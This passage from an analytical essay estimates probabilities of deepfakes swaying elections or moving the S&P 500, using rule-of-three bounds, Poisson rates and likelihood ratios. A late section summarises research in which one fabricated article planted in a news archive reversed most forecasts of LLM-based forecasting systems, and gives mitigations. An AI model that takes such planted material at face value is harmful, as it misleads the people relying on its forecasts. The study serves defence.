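| Conflicting or missing evidence | The judges decide between conflicting analyses; with no analysis by 30 June 2029, the question resolves as "no" | Same |

Whether a market dip meets the forecast's threshold can depend on the starting level and price data used to measure it. Of the earlier estimates of the dip after the fake Pentagon picture, only the largest, 0.31%, would meet it.

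Under the rule in the table, a quick and complete recovery never counts as a lasting fall, and a permanent 1% fall counts about two-thirds of the time. A simpler rule, that the index must still be 1% lower a day later, would be less accurate because the index moves by about 1% on an ordinary day. It would miss a permanent fall of exactly 1% about half the time, and it would wrongly count a fall that reversed within minutes about 16% of the time.

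Both versions exclude the false White House and tariff reports, which contained no deepfake. An investor who worries about false news in general should drop the AI requirement. The requirement would also be hard to enforce for text, since one can rarely tell from a one-line headline whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

Large stakes would be a mistake for either question because a trader who had bet heavily on "yes" could profit by releasing a fake. Metaculus generally discourages questions that reward harmful acts.

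### Three factors

The probability that researchers establish a real effect on an election is the product of three others:

P(established) = P(large enough effect) × P(capable study, given the effect) × P(judges agree, given the study)

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake moves the margin by at least 1 point in some eligible election | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Researchers carry out a study able to detect it | 5% | 10% | 20% |
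| The judges agree on the cause | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All three | 0.15% | 1.25% | 7% |

The probability that an effect is established must be lower than the probability that it occurs, because a study could fail to appear or the judges could disagree. In the middle column, the effect is 20 times as likely to occur as to be established.

The figures in the top row come from the earlier conversion of laboratory effects into votes. With that formula, a fake whose effect doesn't fade must reach about 22% of voters to move the margin by 1 point. That is nearly four times the average reach of the six well-known fakes in the 2024 UK survey. A shift that large should be rare in any one election, but if the chance is 0.2% in each of 150 eligible elections, the chance of at least one is 26%.

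The figures for a capable study are low because few fakes leave usable records of who saw them. The 2026 midterms have not settled the matter. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which reports on a meeting of researchers held days before the vote, still lists AI's effectiveness among the open questions. Even a capable study may not convince everyone, so it is far from certain that the judges will agree.

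A question can also resolve as "yes" by mistake:

P(yes) = P(real effect established) + P(false finding accepted)

In the earlier example, three studies of a 0.3-point effect had a 22% chance of producing at least one estimate above the threshold. Without judges, most "yes" outcomes would be mistakes. Even if judges reject 95% of such findings, the chance of a mistaken "yes" is about 1.1%, nearly as high as the 1.25% chance of a correct one.

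Splitting a question into parts seems to help somewhat. Bosse and colleagues had AI systems forecast real events with and without first working through subquestions, and the subquestions improved the average Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. But errors in the parts compound when the parts are multiplied. If each of the three factors is a fifth too low, their product is about half what it should be.

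Another problem with the probability that an effect occurs is that nobody can score it against an outcome. For subjects of this kind, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgements as a partial substitute. This rewards people who understand the arguments, but it would also reward them for predicting a mistake that everyone shares.

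### What a clean record can rule out

No one has yet established an effect of this size in a national election. Surgeons face a similar problem when they estimate the risk of an operation that has gone well every time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend taking 3/*n* as the approximate upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate when no events have occurred in *n* cases and *n* is above 30.

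The rule gives the highest rate *r* at which a clean record would not be surprising. The chance of no events in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 60 elections, the upper limit on *r* is 3/60, or 5%.

The calculation assumes that researchers would have noticed every effect. If each real effect had only a chance *d* of detection, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *rd*)ⁿ, and the limit becomes:

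upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*)

With 60 elections and a 10% chance of detecting each effect, the limit rises from 5% to 50%. Deepfakes could have moved the margin by a point in half of the elections without making the clean record surprising. The record therefore can't rule out such a high rate, though evidence that political persuasion is difficult makes it implausible.

The choice of *n* also matters. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security's first count covered 112 national elections, of which 19 showed signs of AI interference.

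| Elections counted | Upper limit, every effect detected | Upper limit, half detected | Upper limit, one in ten detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 (all in the count) | 2.7% | 5.4% | 27% |
| 60 (example) | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 19 (AI interference found) | 16% | 32% | No limit |

The figure in the bottom row is slightly too high because the rule is less accurate for small samples. Unlike the top row, it estimates how often fakes have an effect where people are known to have used AI. A forecaster who wants the rate for all elections needs the 112, while one who already knows a fake is circulating needs something closer to the 19.

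The product *n* × *d* works like the number of elections that researchers searched perfectly, which is six in the example. Adding a thousand local races that nobody examined would not help, because it would raise *n* and lower the average *d*, leaving the product at six.

The formula also assumes that the elections are independent and have the same rate and chance of detection. The races in the 2026 midterms were not independent, since they shared a national swing and many of the same sponsors. The rate may not be constant either, because the technology and the spending on AI ads have changed so much since 2023.

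Ecologists have developed this reasoning further because they need to know when an invasive species has gone from an island. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, rearrange the formula given earlier for an unsuccessful search. The result shows how good a search must be, given the probability of absence before it (the prior) and the probability wanted after it (the target):

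required chance of detection = (1 − prior ÷ target) ÷ (1 − prior)

If managers are already 90% sure that the rats are gone and want to be 95% sure, they need a search with a 53% chance of finding any that remain. To be 99% sure, they need a 91% chance. The same percentages apply to a forecaster who is 90% sure that a fake did not move a particular election by a point. Comparing the result with the polls has far less than a 53% chance of detecting an effect that small.

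Elections also differ from ecology and veterinary medicine in how people handle false alarms. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that analysts of animal disease usually assume there are no false alarms, because investigators follow up each positive result until they confirm or disprove it. Nobody did that kind of checking before journalists wrote that a recording had swung Slovakia's election. The count of zero therefore depends on a judgement that such claims lack evidence.

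### Rates for market events

Fakes can reach markets on any day, so a rate per year is more useful than a rate per election. If events happen independently at a steady average rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and:

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

One deepfake, the Pentagon picture, seems to have briefly moved the S&P 500 in the four years from 2023 to 2026. That gives a rate of 0.25 a year and a 39% chance of at least one similar event in 2027 or 2028. With only one event, this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.006 to 1.4 a year, which gives a two-year probability between 1% and 94%. If the Pentagon dip falls short of the 0.3% threshold, there have been no events, and the upper limit is 0.75 a year, or 78% over two years.

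A 1% fall that lasts a day is much less likely. Of the three false reports that detectably moved the index between 2013 and 2026, only the tariff headline moved it by more than 1%, and none of the moves lasted a full day. Zero events in 14 years gives an upper limit of 0.21 events a year, or a 35% chance of at least one in two years. As an estimate, 35% is far too high because it ignores how quickly traders and officials correct false claims about public events.

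A better estimate multiplies the rate of brief falls (0.25 a year) by the share that reach 1% (one in three) and the share of those that last (one in twenty). This gives about 0.004 lasting falls a year, or a 0.8% chance of one over two years. The one in twenty is a guess, since none of the three known cases lasted.

The forecast assumes a steady rate of brief falls, but the rate could increase or decrease. If it rose gradually from 0.25 to 0.5 a year over the two years, the probability would be 53% instead of 39%. Traders could also learn to ignore unconfirmed pictures, which would lower the probability.

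### Illustrative ranges through 2028

All the figures below are the author's own illustrative judgements, not published estimates.

| Event | Low | Middle | High | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake moves the margin by at least 1 point in an eligible election in 2027 or 2028, detected or not | 10% | 25% | 50% | How often one fake reaches a fifth of the voters |
| Researchers establish such an effect by the end of 2030 | 0.2% | 1% | 7% | Whether anyone carries out a study able to detect it |
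| A deepfake causes a brief fall of at least 0.3% in the S&P 500 | 18% | 39% | 70% | The yearly rate, set at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.6 |
| A deepfake causes a fall of at least 1% that lasts a day | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | How long a false claim can go without disproof |

The range for an established effect excludes mistaken findings. Someone forecasting how the question will resolve should add about a percentage point for those.

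Higher published figures may be for a different kind of event. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-related false information by 2030 at 12.8% on average, assuming no additional measures against AI risks. Catastrophic meant, for example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a civilisational scale. It would be hard to agree on whether the last of these had happened. The category also covers AI systems that spread falsehoods "inadvertently", whereas impersonators do so deliberately. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

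Showing that a forecaster's low probabilities are calibrated takes a long record. By the rule of three, she would need to give a 1% chance to about 300 independent events, and have none of them happen, to show that the true rate is probably no higher than 1%. No one will collect that many forecasts on deepfakes alone, so her record has to include other kinds of rare events.

### Updating on new evidence

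New evidence should change a forecast according to how much more likely that evidence is if the forecast event happens than if it does not. This ratio is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A forecast of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Evidence that is three times as likely if the event happens as if it doesn't raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%.

Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use AI in ads after heavy losses in the midterms. Suppose a forecaster had given a 30% probability that the ads moved at least one statewide race by a point. How far the headline should lower that forecast depends on the evidence behind it. If the evidence is mainly that the ads' sponsors lost, those defeats would have been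 almost as likely had the ads gained them a point, because the national swing was so large. With a likelihood ratio of 0.9, the forecast falls only to 28%. A comparison of voters who saw the ads with similar voters who did not would justify a much larger change.

The next table applies this to possible future evidence. The likelihood ratios are illustrative too.

| New evidence | Forecast it bears on | Likelihood ratio | Change in forecast |
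|---|---|---|---|
| A survey that corrects for false memories finds that one fake reached 30% of voters | 1-point effect on an election | 3 | 25% to 50% |
| A large randomised test finds AI attack ads 3 points more persuasive than conventional ones | Same | 4 | 25% to 57% |
| The same test finds a difference below half a point | Same | 0.5 | 25% to 14% |
| The number of known fakes doubles | Same | 1.1 | 25% to 27% |
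| A new video generator fools nearly everyone | Same | 1.2 | 25% to 29% |
| A false report without AI lowers the S&P 500 by 1% for a day | Lasting fall caused by a deepfake | 5 | 0.8% to 4% |

Reach deserves weight because it limits every later step in the exposure chain, and spending is a rough guide to it. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, October 2026) gives figures that work out to about $470,000 per ad, which buys nearly 16 million viewings at 3 cents each. The count of 231 deepfakes that Postiglione and colleagues collected from the 2024 campaign is very weak evidence about votes because it doesn't include reach.

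A rising count of deepfakes may also show only that people have switched tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on election deepfakes mentions an Indian fact-checker that reviewed about ten times as many cheapfakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes. If half of those items had been made with AI instead, the number of deepfakes would be about six times as high, but the total number of deceptive items would be the same.

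Making fakes more realistic can have only a limited effect, because many people already believe them. In the Utah study, 58.7% of people who watched an AI-generated video thought it was real.

Tests of AI tools have a similar limitation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which most popular chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even items they had made themselves. This matters for detection, but it does not show that anyone saw such an item or voted differently.

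For markets, the most informative sign would be a price that fell after a false report and did not recover. That would contradict the main reason for keeping the forecast low, even if the report did not involve AI. Another five-minute dip would raise the estimated rate of brief falls, but it would also be one more case of the market correcting itself.

It helps to decide in advance which evidence would change the forecast most. In *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 21 AI experts and 3 highly skilled forecasters proposed questions whose answers would most change their views on risks from AI. A simple way to apply the same idea is to calculate how much the forecast would change on average, in either direction, over all possible answers. Suppose the randomised test has a 10% chance of a result that would raise a 25% forecast to 57%. Any other result must then lower it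 to about 21%, because the average forecast has to stay at 25%, so the expected change is about 6 points. If the number of fakes has a 70% chance of doubling, and doubling would raise the forecast from 25% to 27%, the expected change is less than 3 points.

Forecasts with a deadline should also decrease as time passes without an event. At 0.25 events a year, the chance of a brief fall is 39% with two years left and 22% with one year left.

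### Fabricated news and automated forecasts

Forecasters increasingly use language models that search the news and return a probability, and a fake can mislead these systems too. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) had a model write one fabricated article for each of several hundred questions about shares, politics, sports and the economy. Giving a forecasting model the article reversed 74% of opposing forecasts on prediction-market questions and 82% on share prices.

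Searching more widely made the systems more likely to find the fake article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions and let them search a news archive that contained it. On share-price questions, the systems found the article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a simpler system that searched once. On political questions, one system reversed 63% of its opposing forecasts and the other reversed 74%.

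Average accuracy barely changed, because the fabricated articles sometimes pointed in the right direction. A user who checked only the system's track record would therefore miss the manipulation. Asking the models whether an article is fake does not solve the problem either, because they flagged 98% of the fabricated articles but also 46% of the genuine passages. At those rates, if one article in a hundred were fake, only about 2% of the flagged articles would be fake.

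*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) considers a similar attacker, who can publish on content farms or sites that resemble news wires but has no access to the forecasting system. Established outlets can carry an attacker's material too. Ahmed reports that OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets around the world.

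A forecaster can limit the damage by writing down a base rate before running the search and then checking which article changed the system's answer. If the forecast depends on one event, she should look for a source that confirmed it independently, since ten articles that repeat the same wire report count as one piece of evidence.

### Acting on a small probability

A low forecast can still justify precautions. A precaution is worth its price if:

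cost < probability × loss × share of the loss prevented

Suppose an election office estimates a 1% chance that a fake message about voting will force it to rerun a local election, at a cost of $20 million. A plan for answering false messages costs $50,000 and would halve the risk. The expected saving is $100,000, so the plan is worth buying, as it would be at any probability above 0.5%.

It is better for officials to state the 1% and explain the $20 million than to call the risk 20% to get the plan approved. At 20%, the same reasoning would justify spending up to $2 million, perhaps taking money from poll workers or from protection against more likely problems. If several years then pass without a fake, the people who approved the money may stop listening to the office's other warnings.

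Ramsey and colleagues also separate probability from cost when deciding how long to keep searching for an invasive species. Stopping too early lets survivors spread, and searching too long wastes money. One method is to stop when the combined expected cost of the two mistakes is lowest, so managers search longer when survivors would do more damage, even if survivors are no more likely.

The same calculation works for fraud. A company might spend $20,000 a year on calling back a known number before every large transfer. If the callbacks would prevent 80% of thefts like the $25 million one at Arup, they pay for themselves when the yearly chance of such a theft is above 0.1%.
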